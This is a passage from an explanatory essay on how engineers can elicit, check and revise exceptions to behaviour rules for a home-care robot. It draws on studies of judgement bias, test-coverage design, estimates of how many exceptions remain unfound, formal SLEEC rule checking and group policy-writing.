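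When he asks again, he should use the cases that produced new exceptions, in a different order and with the framing reversed. If he first described the robot as refusing her request, he could now describe it as leaving the curtains closed. Effortmark reports that people who care little about an issue are more likely to change their answers, and that people can judge quite well how strongly they feel. To save time, he could therefore ask how sure she is of each verdict and repeat only the cases she is unsure of. Waiting a few weeks would make it harder for her to repeat her answers from memory. If she still gives the same verdict, it probably didn't depend on how he first asked, although she may have come to believe something he suggested.

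## How can one tell whether enough cases have been shown?

The impression that a rule is complete is a poor guide to when to stop showing cases, because people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. After a dozen cases, the resident can't think of anything else and the rule looks complete to both her and the interviewer, so she will probably tell him to stop.

### What people don't notice is missing

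The classic demonstration concerns a car that won't start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people read a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some of them saw a tree with three of the six branches cut off. The instructions warned that the main branches probably didn't cover everything, so people who noticed a gap could assign the missing failures to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

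| Who saw which tree | People | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

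The last column adds up what people with the full tree gave to "other" and to the branches missing from the cut-down tree. One group of students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other", and another group moved 28%. Both groups spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a cut-down tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share, though the figure is rough because there were so few of them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

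Researchers disagree about the cause. Fischhoff and his colleagues thought that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overlook problems that the diagram leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations. One was ambiguity, since a person who can't see an ignition branch may count a bad spark plug as an engine problem. The other was credibility, meaning that people trust an expert's diagram to include whatever matters. They found that ease of recall was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it, but attributed none of the error to credibility.

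Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that these explanations are not enough. They think people start by dividing the probability equally among the options given and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, an increase by a factor of 1.75. The share that students gave to "other" rose by a factor of 1.8 in one group, close to that ratio, but by 2.9 in the second, so which branches were missing must have mattered too. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed this bias toward equal shares.

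Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) covers a wider range of judgements and finds that people think an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen. "Some other exception" therefore sounds less likely than "her daughter is asleep, or the robot is holding her up, or a stranger is asking", even though it includes all three. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies, but the students given the fault-tree question were estimating frequencies and still made large errors.

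On any of these accounts, whether the resident says her list of exceptions is complete depends partly on how the interviewer has organized it. If he summarizes the exceptions under "privacy" and "safety" and asks whether anything is missing, she may say no because the headings seem sensible. Asking how sure she is may not help. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time.

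### When the cases themselves get in the way

The cases the resident has just seen may also make her run out of ideas. This effect is called part-list cueing, or part-set cueing, and it made the students miss more objectives after they read four examples. Norman Slamecka reported it in 1968. According to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, researchers first dismissed it as a quirk of procedure but kept finding it. In *Deceitful hints* (2023), Pepe, Moyer and colleagues combined the published experiments and found a medium-sized impairment overall.

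Researchers have proposed that the items shown may block the others, cause people to suppress them, or disrupt the order in which people would have searched their memory. But Lehmer and Bäuml (2018), in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, point out that cues can bring back the context in which someone learned the items, and in some conditions this outweighs the harm. Pepe and colleagues found less impairment when more time had passed between studying the items and recalling them. The resident formed many of her relevant memories years ago, so cases might hinder her less than they hinder people who have just studied a list of words.

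If the person being interviewed has nothing to add at the end of a session, that is only weak evidence about whether she has seen enough cases. The interviewer asked for her own list of exceptions before showing her any cases. He could ask her to write the list again from scratch a few days later, without the cases in front of her.

Lehmer and Bäuml connect part-list cueing with *collaborative inhibition*, in which people who recall things together produce less than they would by working alone and pooling their answers. An engineer who wants exceptions from several residents or carers should therefore collect their lists separately before any group discussion. Separate lists also let her estimate how many exceptions no one has listed.

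### Planning with a grid of features

An engineer can plan coverage before the interview by listing the features that might affect the verdict. Ten features that are each either present or absent make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, far too many to show anyone. But six cases are enough to include every combination of values for every pair of features:

| Feature | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
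|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is undressed | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| It is light enough to see in | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| The window faces the street | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Someone is asleep in the room | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| The robot is holding her up | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Somebody else makes the request | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| She is distressed | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
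| There is a heatwave | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| The robot's battery is low | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| It is before eight in the morning | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

Each feature is present in three of the last five cases, and no two features are present in the same three. Any two features appear together at least once, because two sets of three with no overlap would need six cases. Each also appears at least once without the other, because their sets of three differ. Case 1 has neither, so the cases include all four combinations of any two features.

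Software testers use designs like this because most failures depend on only a few settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in several kinds of software and found that most required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six at once.

An exception to a rule may depend on three features together. For example, the contrast pairs showed that the robot should keep the curtains closed when the resident is undressed, it is light, and people can see in, but none of the six cases has all three features. No six cases could include every combination of three features. Ten features form 120 sets of three, and each set has eight combinations of values, which makes 960 combinations. Each case contains 120 of these, so six cases can include at most 720. Twelve well-chosen cases can include all 960.

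The six cases also make poor interview questions. In case 2 the resident is undressed and distressed, her daughter is asleep, the robot is holding the resident up and somebody else is asking. If the answer is "keep them closed", the interviewer won't know why. A tester can pack many conditions into one test because a computer doesn't get confused or tired. An interviewer would do better to start from one familiar situation and change one or two features at a time. That takes 56 cases (the original, ten with one change and 45 with two) and still covers every pair. At two minutes each, they would take almost two hours, compared with 12 minutes for the six.

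The case he starts from also matters. If he starts with the resident's real flat on an ordinary morning, it is already light and the window faces the street. He then has to change only one detail, so that she is undressed, to find the exception that the six cases missed.

A grid can't reveal an exception that depends on a feature nobody listed. If the engineer never thinks of smoke from a neighbour's barbecue, she can cover every pair, or all 1,024 combinations, and still not learn whether the robot should leave the curtains alone when they are keeping the smoke out. Her 100% coverage would apply only to the features she had listed.

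### Estimating from the overlap between two groups

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting again. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used this method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it.

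Suppose a group of residents finds 20 exceptions to the curtain rule, and a group of carers, working separately, finds 15. Ten exceptions are on both lists. The carers found 10 of the residents' 20, so they seem to find about half of what there is to find, and their 15 suggest a total of 30:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the groups have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 exceptions, which leaves about five. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 29.5 with a standard error of about 3.4, so anywhere from none to about 11 could plausibly remain.

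The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the carers are as likely to find an exception the residents missed as one the residents found. A shared source of cases breaks this assumption. Suppose there are 50 exceptions, but both groups prepare by reading the same collection of incident reports, which illustrates only 30 of them. The residents find 20 of the 30 and the carers find 15, with ten in common. The formula again gives 30, so the engineer believes that five are left when 25 are. Two sets of cases from the same language model could mislead her in the same way.

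Even groups that never share a source can overlap too much, because some exceptions are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious exceptions, each of which a group has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones with a 10% chance. Two groups will each find about 18, with about 13 in common. The estimated total is then about 25, although there are 40. The estimate will be too high if the groups tend to miss different exceptions. For example, if one group consists of day carers and the other of night carers, their lists will overlap very little.

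Someone also has to decide when two exceptions are the same. If one group wrote "she is naked" and the other wrote "she has only a towel on", the engineer could count one exception or two. Missing two of the ten matches would raise the estimate from 30 to 37.5. Before counting, the engineer should also remove any exceptions the resident rejects.

### Estimating from exceptions named only once

The statistician I. J. Good published another method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. It needs only one group and a record of how often each exception came up. Suppose ten residents each name six exceptions, making 60 mentions, and 12 of those mentions are of exceptions that nobody else named. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next mention will be new is the share of mentions that were unique:

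12 / 60 = 20%

This is because a mention picked at random from the 60 has a 12 in 60 chance of being one of the unique ones, which would have been new to anyone who had heard only the other 59. The next mention should have nearly the same chance of being new. If an eleventh resident also names six exceptions, the engineer can expect about one of them to be new.

The remaining 20% could be three exceptions that come up fairly often or 100 that hardly ever do, so it doesn't show how many exceptions are still missing. A related formula from the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for that number. It divides the square of the number of exceptions named exactly once by twice the number named exactly twice. If 12 exceptions were named once and eight were named twice, at least 12² / (2 × 8) = 9 are probably missing. With the same figures, the 20% has a standard error of about eight percentage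 points.

This method works less well for safety rules because it counts mentions, and people mention common situations most. An engineer whose list covers 95% of future mentions might still be missing the exception that prevents a fall. She could estimate coverage separately for exceptions that involve serious harm, but she would have fewer mentions to base that estimate on.

### Where the cases come from

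All of these methods depend on the supply of cases, and each kind of source has its own gaps:

| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Harm that really happened | Near misses, embarrassing events nobody reported, and anything too new to have gone wrong yet |
| Usage logs | How often each situation occurs | Requests people never made, and details the robot doesn't sense |
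| Experts | Dangers that lay people have never met | Ordinary behaviour, and problems outside their own specialism |
| Language models | Many cases quickly | Unusual local circumstances, and topics that the model avoids |

Public records of incidents can badly misrepresent how often different kinds of harm occur. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers over a year, in which the papers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. An engineer who collected robot accidents from the news would probably find many dramatic failures but few incidents involving curtains. A care home's own incident book would be better, but a resident who found herself exposed at the window might not want the incident recorded.

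Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts overlook paths to disaster. Designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that losing pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Dams made floods rarer, but people felt safe enough to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose. These examples suggest questions for the robot's designers. Could one fault disable both the camera that detects undressing and the voice that warns the resident? Will she stop checking the window once she trusts the robot to refuse?

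Usage logs record what people do, but people adapt their behavior to the machine. If the robot once opened the curtains at a bad moment, the resident may now close the bathroom door before she undresses, and the log will show no further problems. Logs from a hundred homes would be more varied, but the robot's sensors would limit them all in the same way.

Combining sources helps because they miss different cases, and it gives the engineer the separate lists that capture-recapture needs. If cases from the incident book and from interviews with carers hardly overlap, she has good reason to continue.

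### Situations outside the sample

These estimates apply only to the population the cases came from. Capture-recapture and Good–Turing can allow for exceptions that are unlikely to come up, but not for those that had no chance of coming up. If all ten residents live alone, none will mention a partner who works nights. The Good–Turing estimate could fall to zero as their answers repeated one another, and the rule would still fail for couples in which one partner works nights.

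Experience limits people in a similar way. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962 and found that they expected future floods to resemble recent ones. They seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. Likewise, residents who have never owned a robot can't report what goes wrong with one, and a new model with a stronger arm would create situations that even experienced owners haven't met.

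The qualification problem means there may be no fixed number of exceptions to estimate. McCarthy's listener could always think of another obstacle, such as a sea monster. An engineer can instead estimate, for example, how many more exceptions similar residents would raise if asked in the same way. She should report who was asked and how alongside the estimate, and make a new estimate when the robot, the homes or the residents change.

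### When to stop

Analysts often rely on their own judgement to decide when to stop. Researchers distinguish four rules that people use: they stop when they have covered a mental list, when their picture of the problem no longer changes, when the latest answers add little, or when they feel they have enough. *Stopping Rule Use During Information Search in Design Problems* (Browne and Pitts, 2004) found that experienced systems analysts' choice of rule was related to the amount and quality of the requirements information they gathered. But all four rules depend on the analyst's own sense of the problem, which the fault-tree experiments give reason to distrust. The same problem affects the proposal by Townsend and colleagues to stop when more work would no longer raise anyone's confidence.

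Interviewers in social research usually aim for *saturation*, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, checked when this happened in 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. The first 12 interviews produced 100 of the 114 codes, or labels for topics in the answers, and the other 48 produced the remaining 14. People often cite the study to justify stopping at about 12 interviews. This is reasonable for finding the main themes, but someone looking for rare exceptions also needs the last 14 codes.

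In *What Is an Adequate Sample Size?*, Francis and colleagues (2010) proposed a more explicit rule, which is to do at least ten interviews and then stop after three in a row with no new themes. The advantage is that the researcher has to commit to the rule in advance. But if one interview in five would still reveal something new, three in a row will reveal nothing new about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

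The same arithmetic applies after the robot is in use. If *n* independent requests produce no new exception, the rate of new exceptions could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A resident who asks for the curtains twice a day makes 600 requests in 300 days. If none of them produces a new exception, exceptions could still be arising as often as once in 200 requests, or about every 100 days.

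How much of that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed exception could do. If the robot wakes a visitor, the resident can correct the rule afterwards, so the interviewer could reasonably leave such exceptions to be found in use. He should keep looking for longer where one mistake could expose the resident to the street or make her fall. There, he should decide how many cases to show before he starts, and include cases from a second source that neither he nor the resident supplied.

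## What should change when a verdict contradicts the rule?

Suppose the resident has another rule: whenever she falls, the robot must call her daughter. The interviewer describes a night when she slips in the hallway at three in the morning, feels no pain and gets up with the robot's help. Her daughter has just worked six night shifts in a row and is asleep at home. The resident says the robot shouldn't call.

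Under the basic procedure, the interviewer would check that she stands by her verdict and then add an exception for falls that don't hurt. But people don't always feel an injury at once, and she may have been thinking about her daughter's sleep instead of her own safety. Her verdict could mean that the rule is too strict, or it could be the kind of mistake she made the rule to prevent.

### Trusting the case, the rule or neither

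One view is that she should trust her verdict on the case over her rule, because the rule was only her attempt to summarise all the nights, and she is better at judging a particular one. If Lerner and Leslie are right that people overlook the "always" in a moral rule, she may never have meant "whenever" literally.

The opposite view is that she made the rule for nights like this one. She decided in advance, while calm, because she knew that after a fall she would want to avoid a fuss. If she can rewrite the rule whenever she is tempted to, it no longer protects her. Some of the people in Baron and Leshner's experiments who still said "never" after finding a counterexample may have reasoned this way.

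In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls allows either the rule or the verdict to change. He starts from *considered judgements*, which people make with confidence and in conditions that favour good judgement, such as when they are not frightened and do not stand to gain. He then looks for principles that would explain those judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, a person revises one or the other, going back and forth until the principles and judgements agree. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. It is provisional, because a new case can create another conflict.

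For the resident, the next step might be a second case. In it, she has the same fall and feels fine, but by morning she can't stand. Now she wishes the robot had called somebody. She still doesn't want it to wake her daughter, so she decides it should call the care service's night line after any fall at night. She has given up part of her verdict, since the robot does call for help, and part of her rule, since it no longer calls her daughter.

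A common objection is that this method makes a person's views consistent without making them correct. Someone could drop any inconvenient verdict, and people who start from different judgements could end with different rules. The objection matters more for falls, where the resident can be wrong about the danger, than for the curtains, where the engineer wants to know what she accepts. Rawls later described a wider version of the method, in which people also consider the arguments for rival principles. Similarly, the interviewer should tell the resident what a nurse would say about delayed symptoms before she settles on a rule.

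Townsend and colleagues also allow either the verdict or the principle to change, since they expect that people will sometimes have to revise a principle when they apply it in a new setting.

### Abstract and concrete judgements

Higher courts face a version of the resident's problem, since they can assess whether a law is constitutional by working through one person's case or by considering the question in general terms. *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox* (Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen, 2020) reports a series of experiments in which both lay people and professional judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same issue, depending on whether they considered it in the abstract or through a concrete case.

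In earlier research, people often endorsed punishment for a concrete misdeed that they would have opposed if the circumstances had been described abstractly. In the surveys on three-strikes laws, however, support for harsh sentences fell when people considered specific situations. Concrete cases can therefore make people either harsher or more lenient, presumably depending on which details the case includes.

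Struchiner and his colleagues worked in Brazil, where judges have a tradition of giving weight to the particulars of a case. Judges elsewhere might be more consistent if their training taught them to apply rules as written. Bystranowski and Rodríguez Hannikainen, in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, tested this by comparing two countries. They found no significant differences between them, even for professionals, and concluded that the effect is robust in law. A study with too few participants can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't establish that legal training makes no difference. The resident's rule about falls is clear-cut, and according to the same paper, the Brazilian research found the effect for clear-cut rules as well as broad constitutional principles.

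None of this shows which of the two answers is better. A judge who believes in applying rules as written will see the verdict on the case as a lapse, while one who believes in attending to particulars will see it as a correction. Each could be right about different details. In the resident's case, the absence of pain bears on whether she needs help. Her daughter's exhaustion makes the call feel unkind, but it doesn't affect whether the resident is injured.

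The interviewer can find out which detail mattered by using a contrast pair. He describes the same fall, but the robot would call a night nurse who is already awake. If the resident now wants the call, her verdict depended on her daughter's tiredness. This doesn't settle whether it should have, so he then puts the rule and both verdicts in front of her and asks what she wants to change:

| Her answer | What changes |
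|---|---|
| "I hadn't thought of that. It shouldn't call then." | The rule gains an exception |
| "I felt sorry for her, but it should still call." | She withdraws the verdict |
| "It should call, but not her." | The robot's response changes |
| "I don't know." | Nothing yet, and the case stays open |

While a case is undecided, the robot should choose the action that would do less harm if it were the wrong one. An unnecessary call makes somebody lose a night's sleep, but a missed one could leave the resident lying injured, so the robot should follow the rule. With the curtains, it should follow the exception, because a dark room would harm the resident less than being seen naked.

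### From one verdict to a condition

Even when she stands by a verdict, the interviewer still has to decide what the exception is. Imagine that the resident is undressed after her wash, her physiotherapist is in the room, and people are walking past the window. She says that the robot should keep the curtains closed. "Unless she is undressed", "unless she is visible from the street" and "unless she has a visitor" all fit this verdict, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

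| New situation | "Undressed" | "Visible from the street" | "Has a visitor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed and alone, with people passing the window | Open | Keep closed | Open |
| Undressed and alone, with the window facing a blank wall | Keep closed | Open | Open |
| Dressed, with a visitor, and the window facing a blank wall | Open | Open | Keep closed |

If an engineer chose "has a visitor", the robot would refuse to open the curtains whenever a friend visits, and would expose the resident on any morning when she is alone. The three situations in the table would reveal the mistake, because in each of them one wording gives a different answer from the other two. If the resident says "open" every time, no single feature is enough to justify an exception, and the exception probably needs a combination, such as being both undressed and visible.

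The wording can also be too general or too specific. "Unless her privacy is at stake" would cover the case, but might also stop the robot from opening the curtains while she reads a letter. "Unless she is undressed and her physiotherapist is there" covers little beyond the case she judged. Storing the original case beside the condition, as ripple-down rules do, lets anyone who later doubts the wording see what she decided. If the stored cases don't settle the matter, the robot can ask her.

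### Writing the exception down

Townsend and colleagues call their rules SLEEC rules, because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. Several of these researchers have since helped to develop a small formal language for writing such rules. It is close enough to English for lawyers and ethicists to use. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give a short version of the curtain rule:

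`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

The general form is "when *trigger* then *response* unless *condition*". The trigger is an event, the response is something the robot must or must not do within a time limit, and the condition is something the robot can measure. An alternative response can follow the condition.

A rule with "unless" but no alternative response is weaker than it sounds. Troquard and colleagues explain this with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A listener may infer that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely. The speaker is committed only to Ana attending if she is not in Rome. Similarly, the short curtain rule requires nothing when the resident is undressed, so a robot that opened the curtains anyway would not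 be breaking it.

The fuller rule therefore has to state what the robot does in each case. With time limits added for illustration, it could be:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 1 minute
  unless underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 10 minutes
    unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtain within 1 minute
```

A separate rule would make the robot explain its refusal. Troquard and colleagues translate the complete rule, including the explanation but without time limits, into three statements of ordinary logic:

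- If she asks and is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it must not open them and must tell her why.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, it must open them.

Exactly one of the three applies to any request. Each exception is now an explicit condition, so a standard reasoning program can work out what the robot should do.

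The time limits bring back a problem that is hard to see in the English wording. In the SLEEC language, the robot checks the conditions when the resident makes a request. If she becomes distressed because the robot refuses, her distress doesn't count until she asks again. Suppose she first asks at 8:00, undressed but calm. The second line forbids the robot to open the curtains until 8:10. At 8:02 she asks again, now highly distressed, and the third line requires the robot to open them by 8:03. The robot can't obey both lines, so the exception for distress fails in the situation that led Townsend and colleagues to add it.

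Shortening the refusal to one minute removes this conflict, but the rule would then allow the robot to open the curtains at 8:02 for some other reason while the resident is still undressed. She probably never thought about how long a refusal should last. The engineer has to ask her, because the formal rule has to specify a duration.

### What automatic checks can find

Feng and colleagues built software that looks for such problems. It translates the rules into logic and searches for sequences of events that would reveal a fault:

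| Fault | Example | How the software detects it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that always conflicts with others | After a request, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes and another forbids it for 40 | No sequence triggers the rule and obeys every rule |
| A rule that conflicts in some situations | The robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must not open them for 30 minutes after a request, which comes ten minutes after the call | Some sequence breaks no rule at first but leaves the robot no way to obey them all |
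| A redundant rule | The robot must signal as soon as she asks, and open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling, so a 30-minute limit adds nothing | No sequence breaks this rule while obeying the others |
| Rules that block the robot's purpose | It must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it can't stay for 30 minutes | No sequence achieves the purpose and obeys every rule |
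| Rules that permit a known danger | The robot may open the curtains while she is undressed | Some sequence obeys every rule and the danger still occurs |

When the software finds a fault, it highlights the clauses responsible or prints the sequence of events, so people without technical training can see what went wrong.

In the evaluation, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules for nine systems. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the software still found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules, two blocked purposes and 38 dangers the rules failed to prevent. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. Each set of rules took less than a minute to check. The rules for a dressing robot contained 39 exceptions, more than any other set, but produced only one conflict and one genuine gap.

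All eight rule writers also co-wrote the paper, though none of them had developed the method. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the faults a second careful reading would have caught. The conflicts are the most convincing result, because each arose only under a narrow set of conditions that a reader could easily miss. Even so, the software doesn't look for every kind of situational conflict.

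Later work has made the checks easier to use. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents an editor for writing rules and choosing which of the five faults to look for, along with a preliminary study of eight users. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends first fixing rules that always conflict, since these also create conflicts in every situation that triggers them. It recommends leaving redundant rules until last, because they are the least serious fault and repairing a conflict can affect them.

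None of these checks can find an exception that nobody has raised. The rule "Open the curtains when she asks, unless she is undressed" is consistent even when her daughter is asleep on the sofa. The software can't represent that situation unless somebody has defined "asleep" as something the robot can measure, and even then it would not count waking the daughter as a fault. The last check in the table comes closest to finding a missing exception, but a person must first write down the danger.

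That person can also get it wrong. Feng and colleagues describe a request from a user who is *not* underdressed as a privacy concern in one example and the same request as desirable in a later one. The software would process it either way. In the evaluation, the rule writers rejected six further warnings because they themselves had described the danger too broadly. For instance, they had to discuss whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect their own health sensors.

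The checks can still help indirectly, because a printed sequence of events is a concrete case, and reading one may remind someone of an exception. The rule writers said the software encouraged them to think about missing cases, and 60% of their repairs consisted of adding a rule. An interviewer could read the 8:02 conflict to the resident as a short story and ask what the robot should do.

### When a group writes the rule

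If a care home wants one curtain rule for everybody, a verdict can contradict the rule for some residents but not for others. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PolicyCraft*, built a website that helps groups deal with such contradictions. Anyone can attach a case to a proposed policy. Whoever adds it gives a *label* (how she thinks the current policy applies to the case), a *vote* (what she thinks should happen) and her reason. Others can change the label if they read the policy differently. They see one another's votes only after casting their own.

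If the label is "allow" but most people vote "disallow", a yellow message suggests editing the policy. If the label is "ambiguous" but most people agree on the case, the message suggests clarifying the wording. If most people are unsure, no message appears, because the group needs to discuss the case first. The messages never suggest that voters might be wrong, so the design favours their judgement of the case over the rule.

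Kuo and colleagues tested the website in two university classes, where students wrote policies on using generative AI in their coursework. They randomly divided each class into two groups. One used the full website for three days, and the other used a version without the tools for cases, although its members could still mention cases in discussion. At the end, the students voted on their own group's policies. The researchers counted a policy as having majority support if the votes in favour exceeded the votes against by more than half the number of students in the group.

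| | Class 1, without case tools | Class 1, with case tools | Class 2, without case tools | Class 2, with case tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share with majority support | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Entropy here measures how divided the votes on a policy were:

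−(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

where p is the share of votes in favour and q the share against. An even split gives 1 and a unanimous vote gives 0. For example, a policy that required students to submit their chat logs received 4 votes in favour and 13 against, an entropy of 0.79. A lower figure means more agreement, but not necessarily more support, because a policy that everyone rejects also scores 0.

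The groups with case tools agreed more in both classes. But in the second class they produced only one more well-supported policy than the other group (8 versus 7), and the large difference in percentages came mainly from their writing fewer unpopular ones. There were only four groups, and policies written by the same people aren't independent results. The full website also had AI assistants that the other version lacked, but the 32 students used them only 26 times, so they probably don't explain much of the difference.

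The students' answers suggest that the case tools helped them understand and respond to each other's views. Those with the tools found it significantly easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. Specific cases inspired more than half of the edits and new policies in both versions (58% with the tools and 53% without), but with the tools, 32% of edits and new policies responded to a case that somebody else had shared, compared with 19% without. For instance, one policy allowed students to brainstorm with AI only if the ideas ultimately came from them. Another student added a case that she thought the policy wrongly ruled out, others voted with her, and somebody rewrote the policy, which later won majority support.

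Students from outside the classes rated the policies without knowing how the groups had written them, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. Some liked being able to look up exactly what was allowed, while others found the policies from the case groups too detailed to keep track of. One instructor also thought the students should have combined some similar policies. A group that adds a clause for every case can end up with a rule too long to remember. Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing a shorter policy together with some of the cases. That could work for carers, but a robot would still need the precise version.

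The researchers measured agreement but didn't count the exceptions each group found or test the finished policies on new cases. A group could therefore have agreed on a policy that lacked an important exception.

### Recording a disagreement

Separating labels from votes is useful even without the website. Suppose the resident asks the robot to open the curtains while a neighbour is dozing in her armchair. The current rule has an exception for when "someone is asleep in the room". The resident says the robot should open them, and her daughter says it should keep them closed. If they disagree about whether dozing counts as being asleep, the engineer can fix the wording. But if both think it counts, and the resident doesn't mind waking him, better wording won't resolve their disagreement.

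The engineer should therefore write down more than "no agreement":

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The case, in the words each person heard | The neighbour is dozing in the armchair at ten in the morning |
| What each person thinks the rule now says | Both say that it tells the robot to keep the curtains closed |
| Each person's verdict, taken separately | Resident: open them. Daughter: keep them closed |
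| Each person's reason | Resident: he can sleep at home. Daughter: he has been ill |
| Any fact in dispute | The resident didn't know that he had been ill |
| Whose rule it is, and who else it affects | The resident's rule, but the neighbour loses his sleep |
| What the robot does for now, and who decided | It asks the resident again before opening them. She agreed to this |
| When to ask again | After she has spoken to the neighbour |

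The reasons are worth recording even if a vote would settle the matter. Here they reveal a missing fact, and the resident may change her verdict once she learns it. In a care home, a count of seven to five also wouldn't show whether the five were the people the rule would expose at the window. Townsend and colleagues rate the severity of a rule's effects on each principle, and an engineer could do the same for each person, so that a majority vote doesn't hide a serious harm to one resident.

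More discussion may not produce agreement. Townsend and colleagues warn that it can reveal a deeper disagreement than anyone expected, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. Someone must still decide what the robot does in the meantime. If the engineer records that decision as an exception everyone accepted, the next person to revise the rule will have no reason to reconsider the decision.
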